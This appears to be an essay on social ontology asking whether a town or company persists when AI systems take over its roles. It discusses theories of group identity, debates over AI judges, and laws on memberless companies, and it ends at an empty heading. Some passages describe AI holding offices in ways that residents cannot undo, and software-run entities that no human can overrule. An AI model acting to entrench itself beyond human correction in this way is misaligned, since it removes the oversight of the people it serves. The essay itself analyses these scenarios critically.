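John Greenwood (2019), in *On the Persistence of Social Groups*, argued against the common view that a group survives a change of members because its structure or function continues. Picazo (2022), in *On the Persistence of Absolute Metaphysics*, recounts the two groups Greenwood invented as counterexamples, the philosophy department of Mooseville College and a motorcycle club called the Ravens. Greenwood put special emphasis on how the members see themselves, and concluded that continuity of structure or function is neither sufficient nor necessary for a group to persist.

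A volunteer fire brigade can illustrate both halves of that conclusion. Suppose the council replaces all twelve volunteers with strangers at once. The rota, the engine and the work stay the same, but the old volunteers may well deny that the newcomers are their brigade. If the twelve then stay together and take up mountain rescue, they may insist that they are still the brigade, even though their jobs and purpose have changed.

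A neutral observer might disagree with them, and this is the objection that Greenwood considered. He offered two answers. Perhaps it depends on what best explains how the group behaves before and after the change, its people or its structure. Or perhaps there is no fact of the matter, because the verdict depends on how much weight someone puts on each kind of continuity. He didn't have to choose, since neither answer makes it a fundamental truth that structure carries a group through a change of members. (Picazo went further and argued that there are no fundamental truths of this kind about anything, only truths relative to a theory or a viewpoint.)

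Greenwood's answers do not clearly favor a member-based view. If the choice of theory depends on what it explains, the result for the takeover town is mixed. Its residents explain why it still bears a grudge against the next valley, but the AI and the office it took over explain its court's judgments. If the choice depends on what each person values, someone who cares most about people has no argument against someone who cares most about offices. Greenwood seems to have accepted this, since Lasagni reports that he found both kinds of theory too narrow.

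### Joint commitment

In *On Social Facts* (1989) and later work, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued that people form a group when they are jointly committed to doing or believing something as a body. Such a commitment might be what the twelve dismissed volunteers still share and the strangers who replaced them have yet to acquire.

Her best-known example is two people out on a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain, but a stranger on the same path would not be. The two are committed because each has openly shown the other that he is ready to walk together. Neither can cancel that commitment alone, whereas two people who had each privately decided to go for a walk could drop their own decisions at will.

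Gilbert argued in *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006) that whole populations can be jointly committed in this way, even if their members have never met, as long as they openly express their readiness to be committed and know, in general terms, that others have too. Unlike Locke's agreement, this doesn't require a contract or a promise. But it is doubtful that most citizens have expressed such readiness, since many are born into a state and comply because the alternative is worse.

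Where a joint commitment does exist, it could easily outlast people's jobs. The residents of the takeover town might lose all 100 roles in one day and still be committed to defending one another or keeping up a festival. They could still reproach a neighbour who let the others down, and no resident could end the commitment just by losing interest.

But it matters what the residents are committed to. Gilbert described a political society as jointly committed to upholding certain institutions. Residents who obey the AI court, and expect their neighbours to obey it, may be jointly committed to upholding it. If their commitment was to govern themselves, they can't honour it while AI governs, and after fifty years without a chance to act on it, it may have lapsed without anyone deciding to end it.

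Some philosophers think that even joint commitment is more than we need to explain groups. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that group behaviour is only the synchronized behaviour of interdependent individuals, with no collective person beyond them. This test would be harder for the residents to pass because, although they may still like doing things together, each now depends on the AI for bread and verdicts and hardly depends on the neighbours.

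### Ties and successors

Living members are not enough to keep a group going. Hanschmann imagines a climbing club with three members: one chooses the climbs, another decides how long to spend on them, and the third picks the restaurant. As the club grows, these jobs become obsolete, and it acquires a president, a record keeper and a treasurer. Years later, the remaining members run short of money and interest and decide to stop meeting. The club no longer exists, though they are all still alive. The example also gives the member-based view some support, because the club had earlier survived the loss of its original jobs, although its members did create new ones.

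A society also does not need its original members to live on. In the succession version of the town, they have all died, but few people would say that the town no longer exists.

The usual repair adds two conditions. The members at any time must have ties to one another, such as kinship, regular dealings or a joint commitment, and newcomers must enter under rules that existing members recognize. A society is then the same as one that existed two centuries ago if an unbroken chain of admissions connects the two. The climbing club fails this test because the ties between its members lapsed, and the town of descendants passes because the older residents accepted each new child as one of their own. Locke relied on a similar idea when he wrote of an assembly that continues in its members and their successors, with authority to provide for those successors.

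This brings some roles back into the view, because somebody has to recognize new members. A parent, priest or registrar who does so holds a position with the power to admit them. The rules might also admit candidates that a defender of the view would not want. If the residents formally accepted the AI systems as fellow members and successors, the takeover would become a kind of succession, and the society could continue after the last human resident died.

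*An Approach to the Existence and Persistence of Social Kinds* abandons the search for a single test and proposes that a person survives if at least two of three basic qualities remain, including continuity of mind and continuity of body. It models the persistence of groups on this rule. It also notes that one can view groups as organizations, as interactions between people, or as populations. If the two-out-of-three rule applied to that list, the takeover town would probably pass, since it has kept its population and much of its interaction. But it is unclear why two should be enough, or why the three should count equally.

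### Can people lose all their roles?

If members have to recognize one another, people and roles may be impossible to separate completely. Hawley observed that each of us is a "social individual", with legal capacities and obligations and many other features that we owe to our own attitudes and those of others. People who live together come to rely on one another and expect certain things from each other, so parents, friends and neighbours all hold roles. The people in a society therefore couldn't lose all their roles without the society ending too.

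The argument is good, but it depends more on what "society" means than on how people will behave. Suppose each of the 1,000 residents lives alone with machines that supply food, conversation and childcare, and after some years nobody knows who lives next door. The argument implies that the residents would no longer be a society, but it doesn't show that this can't happen.

Some of these roles are harder for AI to take over than others. AI could take over most of a parent's tasks and some of a friend's, but it can't become the person you grew up next door to. A resident can remain a rights-holder without doing anything, but a right requires only that someone else has the matching duty. If AI systems have all the duties, 1,000 people can hold rights and have no ties to one another.

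A critic might accept that the residents will keep some of these roles but reply that they aren't the roles that make a civilization. Small foraging bands have parents, friends and neighbours too, so these can't be what made ancient Egypt a civilization. Such ties also mostly connect people who know one another. Taxes, temples, a script and a king connected a farmer in Aswan to a scribe in Memphis he had probably never met. If Egyptians had lost their part in all of that, thousands of villages might have remained, each a real community, but with less and less to connect it to the others.

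How damaging this is depends on how much of a civilization people pass on at home. Children learn their first language, their manners and often their religion from family and neighbours, without the help of government institutions. They are unlikely to learn surgery or contract law this way. The residents of the takeover town might keep a culture that their great-grandparents would recognize and still have no part in most of their civilization's activities.

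In Locke's theory, the people judge whether rulers have betrayed their trust, because whoever appoints a deputy must keep the power to discard him. This role needs no office and connects strangers across a whole country, but it is easier to lose than a friendship. Locke thought it a mockery to tell people they may set up a new legislature only after they are enslaved, so he gave them the right to act earlier. Residents who could have dismissed the AI magistrate in the first year of a takeover may still have the right to do so in the fiftieth, but by then none of them may know how to run a court.

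## Whether a role can require a human occupant

On a role-based view, it matters whether the offices still work, and on a member-based view, it matters whether the people are still connected. Some metaphysicians hold a *structural view*, on which a group is both a structure of positions and whatever occupies them. Membership then depends on who holds the positions, so a person can stop belonging by losing a position, without dying or moving away.

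### Occupants as members

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Katherine Ritchie, who argued in *What are groups?* (2013) that a group exists only when every position in its structure has an occupant. A chess club, for example, might have a president, a vice-president, a treasurer and a secretary. These positions are partly defined by the relations between them, such as the president's power to appoint the treasurer. Neither the structure nor the four people who fill it are the club on their own, since another club could have the same positions and the four people might never have met.

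On this view, to be a member of a group is to occupy a position in it, and the occupants can change. On the philosophy podcast Elucidations, Ritchie gave the example of the United States Supreme Court, which has been the same group since 1789 with many different justices.

If membership is occupancy and AI may fill any position, the takeover town still exists, but its members are the AI systems that hold all 100 roles. The living residents who used to hold those roles no longer belong to it. Role takeover and member replacement, which seemed to be separate events, one affecting offices and the other affecting people, are then the same event.

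This makes takeover very similar to succession. In both cases, new occupants fill every role and the structure stays the same. The only difference is that after a takeover the previous members are still alive and can notice the change.

Many people will find that hard to accept, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. If only the 100 roles confer membership, a magistrate stops belonging to her town when she retires, and a newborn doesn't belong to it at all. But a club, Ritchie said, may have positions for members with no special duties, besides those of president and treasurer. A town could likewise have a position of resident, which the 1,000 people would keep after the takeover.

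Someone can deal with an institution every day and hold no position in it. A bakery's customers are not bakers, and a defendant is not part of the court. Whether a town's residents hold a position in it depends on what they can do as residents. They hold something like an office if they can call a meeting and dismiss the mayor, but look more like the town's customers if they can only buy bread and obey verdicts.

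Ritchie also recognized groups whose members simply share a socially significant feature, such as a gender or an ethnicity. The residents could count as such a group, perhaps as the people born in the town. In *What are social groups?*, the philosopher Brian Epstein (2017) shows why this would tell us little about whether the group survives. He imagines a feature that ten people have from April to June, nobody has over the summer, and eleven people have in the autumn. The feature determines who is in the group at each moment, but not whether the spring group and the autumn group are the same one.

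### What may fill a position

A structure can also restrict its occupants. The metaphysician Kathrin Koslicki distinguished constraints on the type of object that may fill a position from constraints on how the occupants are arranged, and Lasagni applies this distinction to social groups. A bicycle frame, for example, needs its two wheels to be round and to stand in line. A court might require its magistrate to be an adult human being, and also to give orders to the clerk and answer to the court of appeal. In such a court, an AI system could meet the requirements about arrangement but would still be ineligible because it is not human.

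Lasagni uses these constraints to answer Greenwood's complaint that structural theories ignore cases in which particular members matter. The band Florence and the Machine has changed musicians since it formed in 2007, and its fans still regard it as the same band. They probably wouldn't if its singer, Florence Welch, left. According to Lasagni, any suitable drummer can fill the drummer's position, but only Welch can fill the singer's, even if someone else could sing every note as well as she does. The political party Forza Italia may similarly have had a leader's position that only Silvio Berlusconi could fill.

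A human-only condition is far less strict than the condition on the band's singer, since billions of people meet it, but breaking it has the same effect. A human-only post remains vacant even if an AI does its work.

Accounts differ on whether a group can survive a vacancy. Ritchie's 2013 formula requires an occupant for every position, so appointing a single AI to a human-only post of magistrate would end the town, as would a magistrate's death a week before the next one was appointed. Hanschmann's account is more plausible. If nobody were the pitcher of the Chicago White Sox, the team might have to forfeit its games, but it would still be the White Sox. Hanschmann also argues that a group with no members at all can't exist, because it would be unable to interact with the material world. If all 100 roles in the town are for humans only, then after the first AI appointments it is still the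 same town with some vacancies, and by the time the last human leaves office it has ended. Hanschmann doesn't specify when in between the town ends.

### Where an occupant condition comes from

People presumably set the condition on Florence Welch's position, through the band's agreement, a record contract and the expectations of fans. Lasagni calls such facts the grounds of a structure and argues that they determine which changes a group survives. In a 2020 referendum, Italians voted to cut their parliament from 945 members to 600. The change in structure was large, but it followed a procedure that the constitution allows, so on Lasagni's account the same parliament continued.

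Few charters mention AI. Lasagni discusses a similar case, in which a committee elects a spokesperson although its charter doesn't mention one. If none of the committee's grounds rules this out, the committee continues to exist. But a group can have several grounds. If the committee also depends on an outside authority that makes all appointments, electing a spokesperson is consistent with the charter but conflicts with that authority.

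Suppose a town is considering an AI magistrate, and its charter doesn't say whether a magistrate must be human. The charter doesn't forbid an AI, but the town's practices are also grounds for deciding whether the role requires a human, and the town has always appointed humans.

Even if only humans have ever held a role, it is hard to tell whether the role requires a human. Every magistrate so far has also been less than three metres tall, and nobody thinks the office requires that. One test is how people would react to an AI in the role. If residents would treat an AI's verdict as void, the practice probably includes a human-only condition, and if they would only find it odd, it probably doesn't. The test gives different results for different offices, and people's reactions may change within a few years. Albania has already given an AI system the title of minister.

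Epstein doubts that one formula could cover all these cases. Ritchie had proposed that two organized groups are identical if and only if they have the same structure, with the same occupants in the same positions, at every time and in every possible situation. Epstein objects that this is too weak for bodies like the US Senate, whose members must also have been elected or appointed. It is too strong for groups that allow no substitutes, because having the same members would be enough to make two such groups identical. The formula also puts no limit on how much a group's structure may change from one moment to the next.

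Epstein's point about appointment matters even in a society that reserves no roles for humans. A skilled lawyer who walks into a courtroom and starts sentencing people is not a judge, because nobody appointed her. Suppose an AI begins by checking a magistrate's citations, later drafts her judgments, and after ten years writes everything while she signs. The town may be willing to have AI magistrates and still not have one, because nobody appointed this AI to the office whose work it does.

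### Rigid and variable embodiment

The philosopher Kit Fine's theory of how wholes are formed shows where a human-only condition would fit. *The Identity of Social Groups* (Fine 2020) describes two kinds of whole. A *rigid embodiment* consists of particular things standing in a particular relation, such as John and Mary as a married couple. A *variable embodiment* has a principle that picks out a rigid embodiment for each time. A family, for example, may consist of John, Mary and their daughter Sue this year, and of those three and a baby next year.

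The relation in a rigid embodiment can itself have parts. Fine builds the one for John, Mary and Sue roughly like this:

R(x, y, z) = Male(x) & Female(y) & Female(z) & Spouse(x, y) & Child(z, x) & Child(z, y)

Here Child(z, x) means that z is x's child.

The first three clauses, which each concern one individual, correspond fairly well to Koslicki's constraints on type, and the last three, which concern pairs, to her constraints on arrangement. A human-only condition would be one more clause about an individual, Human(x). Fine allows a position to be empty, as in a single-parent family, or to hold two people, as in a family with two fathers, without changing the structure.

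If an AI replaced Mary, the rigid embodiment of John and Mary would cease to exist, but it would also cease to exist if John married Ann. Someone who treats the town as a rigid embodiment can therefore say that an AI takeover ends the town, but must also say that every retirement ends it.

Whether a variable embodiment can survive such changes depends on its principle. A court continues after AI takes over all its cases if its principle picks out whatever decides cases, but a principle that picks out the humans on the bench at each time would then pick out nothing. Fine holds that constraints on how a variable embodiment is structured are essential to it, so a town whose principle includes "human" could not drop that requirement and remain the same town. He also imagines a society called the Inconstants, whose policy is to restructure itself radically every year, so a principle might allow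 almost anything. The theory doesn't determine which principle any actual town has.

Fine also allows groups to have parts that are not people. On his account, All Souls College consists of its fellows and its building. If all the fellows go on holiday to Corsica, the college stays in Oxford, because only the building counts towards its location. An AI could belong to the town in the same way, as an important part that occupies no role. Its presence would then not violate any condition on who can occupy a role, though the roles whose work it did might be empty.

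Fine thinks a group holds together largely because its members share the thought that this is *our* congregation or *our* nation. The residents of the takeover town can still think of it as their town. An AI can produce the sentence "this is our town", but it is much less clear that it can have the thought. If it can't, the AIs do the town's work while the residents give the town its unity, a case most structural theories were not designed for.

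### Are some roles for humans only?

A role that only a human can hold is different from a role that it would be wrong to let an AI hold. A corrupt judge should not be a judge, but she is one, and her court still exists. An AI takeover of the town's roles could end the town only if holding those roles requires being human. Several of the best-known arguments against AI officials concern what a society ought to do rather than what it takes to hold an office.

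The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, which has "human persons" in the roles, is clearly about what an institution is. The philosopher Seumas Miller, who wrote the entry, adds that many institutions also have non-human components, such as buildings and raw materials. An AI system could therefore be part of a court on Miller's definition, but only as equipment. Miller begins the definition with "roughly speaking" and doesn't argue for the word "human" in the entry. But he revised the entry in October 2025, when AI candidates for many roles were familiar, so the wording is less likely to be an oversight.

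Miller's own theory does not obviously need to restrict roles to humans. He thinks people in an organization act together towards an end that each of them has. In an army, mortar crews destroy gun emplacements, pilots provide cover and infantry take the ground, all to win the battle. This requires agents who have ends, but showing that they must be human would take a further argument.

The philosopher John Searle holds that collectively accepted rules create institutional roles, as the rules of chess create the bishop. Miller disagrees, arguing that a surgeon's ability to cut and stitch comes before any official permission. Someone who skilfully transplants hearts in a country that forbids it is still, in practice, a surgeon. Neither view permanently limits surgery to humans. An AI that operates well might be a surgeon on Miller's view whatever the rules are, and on Searle's it would be one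 if people generally accepted it as one.

#### Judges who could be judged

Judging may be different from surgery, because a judge exercises power over someone who could have been in her place. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy the people who judge should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A juror who sends a neighbour to prison knows that other neighbours could one day do the same to her, which makes the verdict an exercise of self-rule. An AI judge runs no such risk, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for AI judges when it also puts AIs on trial.

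The joke about robot defendants shows that the argument requires someone who lives under the law he applies, which doesn't strictly have to be a human being. A foreign governor whom no local court can try would fail the test, though he is human, and an AI that could stand trial and lose something by it might pass. The condition is closer to "fellow members only" than to "humans only". It also covers only roles that involve applying the law, so it gives no reason to require that bakers be human.

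In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role reversal is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For instance, human judges might be careful because they fear being put on trial themselves, and a well-designed AI could be careful without that fear. Democracies may need role reversal only while their judges are human.

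This reply works only if the value of role reversal lies in its results. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez insist that we would have reason to keep human judgment in some areas even if machines produced better outcomes by every measure. They argue that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A machine could reduce sentences, so the claim must be that a reduction counts as mercy only when it comes from someone who could have needed mercy themselves. Readers who don't share that intuition will probably side with Ebrahimi Afrouzi.

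Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that democracies have strong reason to keep human judges. A town that replaced them anyway would have a worse court and might have lost part of its self-rule, but it would take a further argument to show that it had no court. Appeals to dignity have the same gap. Tamez and Symons observe in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* that recent debate connects dignity with the intrinsic value of each human person. That bears more directly on how a court should treat a defendant than on what it takes to be a judge.

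#### Decisions in the public's name

The legal theorists Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue in *Inherently Public Goods* (2024) that private bodies cannot provide certain goods, even in principle. Punishment is one of their main cases. If a private company locks up a thief, it may do to him exactly what the state would have done, but on their view he hasn't received the state's punishment. They argue that an act is the state's only if a public official performs it, and they understand officials as agents who defer to the state's judgment.

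If deference is what makes someone an official, as that account holds, an obedient AI might be a better official than most people.

Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* that a decision counts as made in the public's name only if it is transparent, open to public participation and open to challenge. AI algorithms often fail to meet these conditions, and the more a public institution relies on them, the less its decisions are the public's own. Dorfman and Harel consider this failure structural, so they don't expect better engineering to fix it. *Can AI-Based Decisions be Genuinely Public?* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about decisions on punishment, welfare payments and parole.

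The words "often" and "structural" are in some tension. If AI decisions fail the conditions often but not always, some may meet them, such as those of a system that publishes its reasons, takes evidence from residents and reverses its decisions on appeal. Human officials fail the conditions too. A secret tribunal is neither transparent nor open to challenge, and most people would call its judgments illegitimate but would usually still consider them acts of the state.

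Fine's theory suggests why. What a whole does can depend on what the holder of a particular position does. He supposes that a country declares war by its leader declaring war. If an AI really held the leader's position, its declaration would commit the country. Dorfman and Harel could accept that the country was at war but deny that its citizens had in any sense decided on it. In that case, their argument bears much more on whether the residents still belong to their state as its authors than on whether the state persists.

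The human origin of the law does not settle whether a judge must be human. Katherine Forrest, a former US federal judge, described AI as "of us, but not actually us" at an event reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them Yet*. She pointed out that the moral code behind the law comes from rules that humans have agreed on over time. But a judge can apply rules that she had no part in making, as immigrants who become judges do every day.

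### AI systems as agents

An opponent of human-only conditions can point out that societies have long given roles to non-humans such as companies, which employ people, own houses and sue one another. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List argues that companies and states are agents in their own right, and that the same reasoning could apply to AI.

List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals in line with what it represents. He argues that companies qualify because economists can't make sense of what a firm does without treating it as pursuing aims, and when the best explanation of something requires a property, there is provisional reason to think the thing has it. A random crowd of pedestrians doesn't qualify, because treating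 it as an agent doesn't improve any explanation. Capable AI systems meet the same test. List suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence, since an organization is also an agent that people have constructed.

List argues that an agent must meet further conditions to be responsible. He thinks artificial systems that could reason about what they ought to do might qualify as responsible moral agents and have limited rights and legal personhood. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built it to be a moral agent or someone has agreed to take over the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous and that regulators have other ways to check a system's quality.

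If List is right, an AI magistrate can be more than a complicated tool. Legal personhood might even make possible the robot defendants that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson asked for, though a system with nothing to lose from a conviction would still not face the risk that a juror does.

His parallel between companies and AI is weak in one respect, because a company is an agent made up largely of people. When a bank acts as the executor of a will, human beings in the bank read the will, and if they all left, nobody would be sure that the bank still existed. Lasagni notes that the positions in an organized group go to individuals or to groups, so a structural theorist can accept the bank as an occupant and still find humans within it. An AI magistrate may contain no humans at any level. The bank example therefore shows that an occupant need not be a human being, but leaves open whether it must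 contain some.

Being an agent also doesn't make something a member. A hostile neighbouring state is an agent by List's definition, but it isn't a member of the town. His argument removes one reason for denying that AI can hold a position, but the fellow-member arguments remain.

### Who may change the condition?

If the town does reserve some offices for humans, it could repeal the rule, as societies have repealed many others. Britain barred women from serving as magistrates until it changed the law in 1919. The country survived the change, and the office is usually thought to have improved.

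The comparison is not exact, because British women already belonged to the society whose offices were closed to them, and AI systems would come from outside. But societies also admit outsiders, and a country that naturalizes an immigrant may later elect her to parliament. Unless there is something special about being human, an occupant condition can be amended like any other rule. Anyone who thinks "human" is essential to the town has to explain why that condition is more like Florence and the Machine's need for its singer than like the old rule about magistrates.

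Whether an amendment preserves the group depends on who makes it. Lasagni gives the example of a company whose statute rests on its members' consensus. If the members change the statute unanimously, the company persists, because the change respects the consensus that gave the statute its force. A change that went against that consensus would produce a different group.

Suppose the town's council can amend the charter, which reserves council seats for humans. In one version of the story, the human councillors vote to open every office to AI and then gradually give up their seats. In another, AI systems take over the council's work first and then vote to open the offices. The two towns end up with identical charters. But in the second town the council never voted, because its seats were vacant when the vote took place. The AI systems would have had the power to pass the amendment only if it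 had already been in force.

The first town has followed its rules, and the structural view implies that it persists. But its residents may be unable to undo the change. Before the amendment, humans could keep or drop the human-only condition as they chose. Once AI systems hold the council, only they can restore it, and doing so would remove them from their seats. If only the occupants of roles count as members, the residents don't even have a member's standing to complain.

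A careful town could keep the power to make amendments out of the offices it hands over to AI. Fine describes a university department in which no committee lasts more than a year unless the department agrees to continue it. Residents could similarly vote each year on whether to continue the AI court. They could do this without belonging to the court, since Ritchie (2020), in *Social Structures and the Ontology of Social Groups*, allows that a group's persistence may depend partly on the intentions of non-members with authority over it.

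Such a vote has to be about the system that will actually serve. Forrest warned of "model drift", in which an AI built to reflect human values changes in ways its developers would find deeply troubling. Residents who approved an AI magistrate might have a rather different one a few years later, in the same post and under the same name. Human judges change their minds too, but a town can usually tell that it is dealing with the same judge.

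Unwritten conditions are the hardest to protect because they have no amending procedure. Lasagni admits that the practices behind a structure can shift slowly and unintentionally, and leaves open how this affects the group. After thirty years of AI magistrates, a resident of twenty-five has never seen a human one, and the habit that once made the office a human one is gone, though nobody repealed the condition. If residents kept choosing AI magistrates when they could have had human ones, there is a good case that they changed their own practice, but it is hard to see the change as theirs if they were never offered a human.

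### Verdicts on the town

The takeover town is an extreme case, and a partial takeover is more likely. Suppose AI systems hold 80 of the 100 roles.

We can't tell much from the number of remaining roles alone. Each role has between one occupant and several dozen, so the remaining 20 could employ 20 people or several hundred. They could also be roles such as choirmaster and football coach, which would give residents interesting jobs but no control over the town. If they instead include the council members, judges and jurors, the residents could probably take back the other roles. And if the town reserves only those offices for humans, it hasn't broken any of its occupant conditions.

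Responsibility is also harder to assign in a mixed town. In July 2025, at the University of Oxford's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, the philosopher David Storrs-Fox gave a talk on whether a group agent made up of humans and AI can be blameworthy. If 20 human officials and a large number of AI systems together decide to dam the river and flood the next valley, the valley's farmers may be able to blame only the town as a whole.

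The table below gives the verdicts on the mixed case and the four original outcomes. The last column assumes that all 100 roles require a human. Family and friendship are not among the 100 roles, so the structural verdicts on disappearance would be weaker for anyone who counts them as part of the town's structure. "Ties" means the connections between residents that a member-based view requires.

| Outcome | Role-based view | Member-based view | Structural view, any occupant allowed | Structural view, humans only |
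|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succession: descendants hold the roles | Persists | Persists, if existing members admitted each newcomer | Persists, with the descendants as members | Persists, with the descendants as members |
| Takeover: AI holds all 100 roles | Persists | Persists while the residents keep their ties | Persists, with the AI systems as members; the residents belong only if "resident" is itself a position | Has ended, because every post is vacant |
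| Disappearance: the residents remain but the roles are gone | Has ended | Persists while the residents keep their ties | Has ended, because no positions are left | Has ended, because no positions are left |
| Abandonment: residents and roles are both gone | Has ended | Has ended, unless the residents left together and kept their ties | Has ended | Has ended |
| Mixed case: AI holds 80 of the 100 roles | Persists | Persists while the residents keep their ties | Persists, with the AI systems and the remaining human officeholders as members | Has 80 vacant posts; has ended if every post needs an occupant, and may persist if vacancies are allowed |

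## How the law treats corporations, states and peoples that lose members or offices

Judges usually have to settle cases like the takeover town's, which philosophers can leave open. When a company's last owner dies, or foreign officers take over a country's ministries, someone has to decide who owes the old debts and who may sell the buildings, which often requires deciding whether the company or country still exists.

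### Companies that outlive their owners

In company law, a member is an owner, such as a shareholder. The people who work for a company need not be members.

William Blackstone explained in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) why corporations are useful. Suppose someone gives land to twenty scholars for the purposes of learning. The scholars will die, and every change of hands will need another deed. If the law treats the twenty and all their successors as a single person, no new deed is needed. Lawyers call this perpetual succession, and Blackstone compared it to the Thames, which is the same river although its water is always changing. But he wrote that a corporation could still end, for example by the natural death of all its members.

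Company law has since loosened even that limit, because shares pass to someone else when their owner dies. L. C. B. Gower's textbook describes a wartime bomb that killed every member of a private company at their general meeting. The company survived, and Gower wrote that even a hydrogen bomb could not have destroyed it.

A company's legal identity depends even less on its offices. A company can replace its directors and whole workforce at once and still owe its existing debts. It can also dismiss everyone, stop trading and stay on the public register for years. Creditors can still sue such a company, although on a role-based view it should have ended when its roles stopped working. The law ties a company's identity to its registration, which lasts until a further legal act removes it. This makes it easy to check whether a company is the same one, but the check shows little about what happens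 inside it.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern (2019) argued in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that American law already allows a company to have no owners. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners can organize it almost however they like through a private contract called an operating agreement.

A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then has the company adopt an operating agreement that requires it to act on the output of a particular piece of software, and transfers to the company any machinery the software runs on and any rights in the code. Finally, the founder withdraws without being replaced. The company can still own a house, sign contracts and go to court. Regulators can still fine it, and the state can still ask a judge to dissolve it, but nobody inside it can overrule the software. In Bayern's account, the software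 can be something simple, such as an automatic broker of cloud storage.

Most of the argument is about whether an LLC can continue without any members. More than twenty states base their statutes on a uniform act under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this is only a default, which the operating agreement may change or remove. New York's statute similarly allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets.

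Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, replied that New York defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so a company with no members is no longer an LLC. This resembles the argument based on the words "human persons" in the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition of an institution. Bayern answers that a statute's definitions don't override its working rules, and that New York's statute provides for companies temporarily without members. Virginia lets an LLC begin without any. If the definition doesn't rule out six months without members, it is hard to see how it could rule out a longer period.

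Bayern seems to have the stronger argument about the wording of these provisions, but their ordinary uses differ from his. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2017) gives the example of a wealthy family's LLC whose employees carry on as normal while a separate process finds new members. Everyone involved expects those members to arrive. A judge could accept this temporary gap and still refuse to treat a permanent absence of members the same way.

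Scherer also thinks courts would reject the result as absurd. Bayern replies by asking who would bring the case. Suppose a robot's company buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours discover the arrangement eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. They may dislike it, but it has not obviously wronged them, and it would be odd to give the seller back the house and let her keep the money. Even if a court did order dissolution, the company would go on existing while someone settled its affairs, which can take years. All this is a prediction about judges, though, and they may be less patient when the company has cheated somebody.

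Even if courts did require members, the members wouldn't need any power. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join an LLC whose operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision. Twenty of them take a further payment to vote no every time. At most 980 can ever vote yes, so the software stays in charge. This LLC is very close to the takeover town, since its 1,000 members are alive but can't decide anything. Bayern also describes two LLCs that own each other, so that each has a member but no human owns either.

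These devices show that a membership requirement may achieve little if a lawyer can satisfy it with a list of names. Bayern, in *Autonomous Organizations*, concedes that an entity no living person can easily change may become poorly suited to its circumstances over decades or centuries, while still bound by the wishes of founders long dead. It would still be the same company, even if nobody wanted it any more.

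### Proposals and prohibitions in 2026

The law professor Lynn LoPucki objected that companies under algorithmic control would help people evade responsibility, conduct illegal business and escape democratic control. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, reviews that criticism and reports that no jurisdiction has enacted a law specifically about forming such companies. Bayern's argument therefore still rests mainly on general statutes.

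A narrower proposal in Delaware, the House of Representatives' draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company" with an AI agent as its manager and a perpetual duration. Such companies would at first be allowed only in a supervised trial. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the legislature (*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026).

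The draft treats the loss of a member more severely than the loss of the manager. The company must have exactly one member, either a living human being or an ordinary Delaware business entity. If that member dies or dissolves and leaves the place empty, the company dissolves too, and the operating agreement can't provide otherwise. If the company loses its AI manager, the member has to run the business and appoint another AI within 30 days. After 30 days without one, a court may dissolve the company or choose a different remedy. So an AI could run the company for a century without ending it, as long as the company always had a member. Bayern's fourth step would fail under these rules, and so would his pair of companies that own each other, because one artificial intelligence company may not be the member of another.

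The manager's post also has a condition on who can hold it. The manager must be an AI, whereas people usually propose requiring a human. A human may fill in only until the next AI manager arrives.

Supporters want the new form mainly for the sake of liability. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Fortune, 2026), Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez present the plan and argue that a legal identity creates a defined party that can be held responsible and made to pay damages. Claudio Zucca replies that AI entities cost almost nothing to create (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). An owner could avoid paying victims by dividing one business among hundreds of entities and keeping the assets out of any that might cause harm. To prevent this, Delaware's draft requires the member to keep the company adequately funded.

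Argentina's government has proposed allowing companies that AI agents or robots can operate and that need no human shareholders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, found that even the most autonomous version needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the obligations it takes on at formation. The bill would dissolve that kind of company if its main program could never run again, which ties the company's survival partly to its software. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reported in August that a Senate committee had resumed debate on the bill. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), the government decided to change the part on automated companies after objections.

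Other legislatures are moving the opposite way. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had enacted laws denying AI legal personhood by 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, would also bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of any company, which would legally reserve thousands of posts for humans. The bill wouldn't settle whether a company that broke this rule had ceased to exist. Companies break rules about who may be a director fairly often, and they usually survive.

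### States that lose their governments

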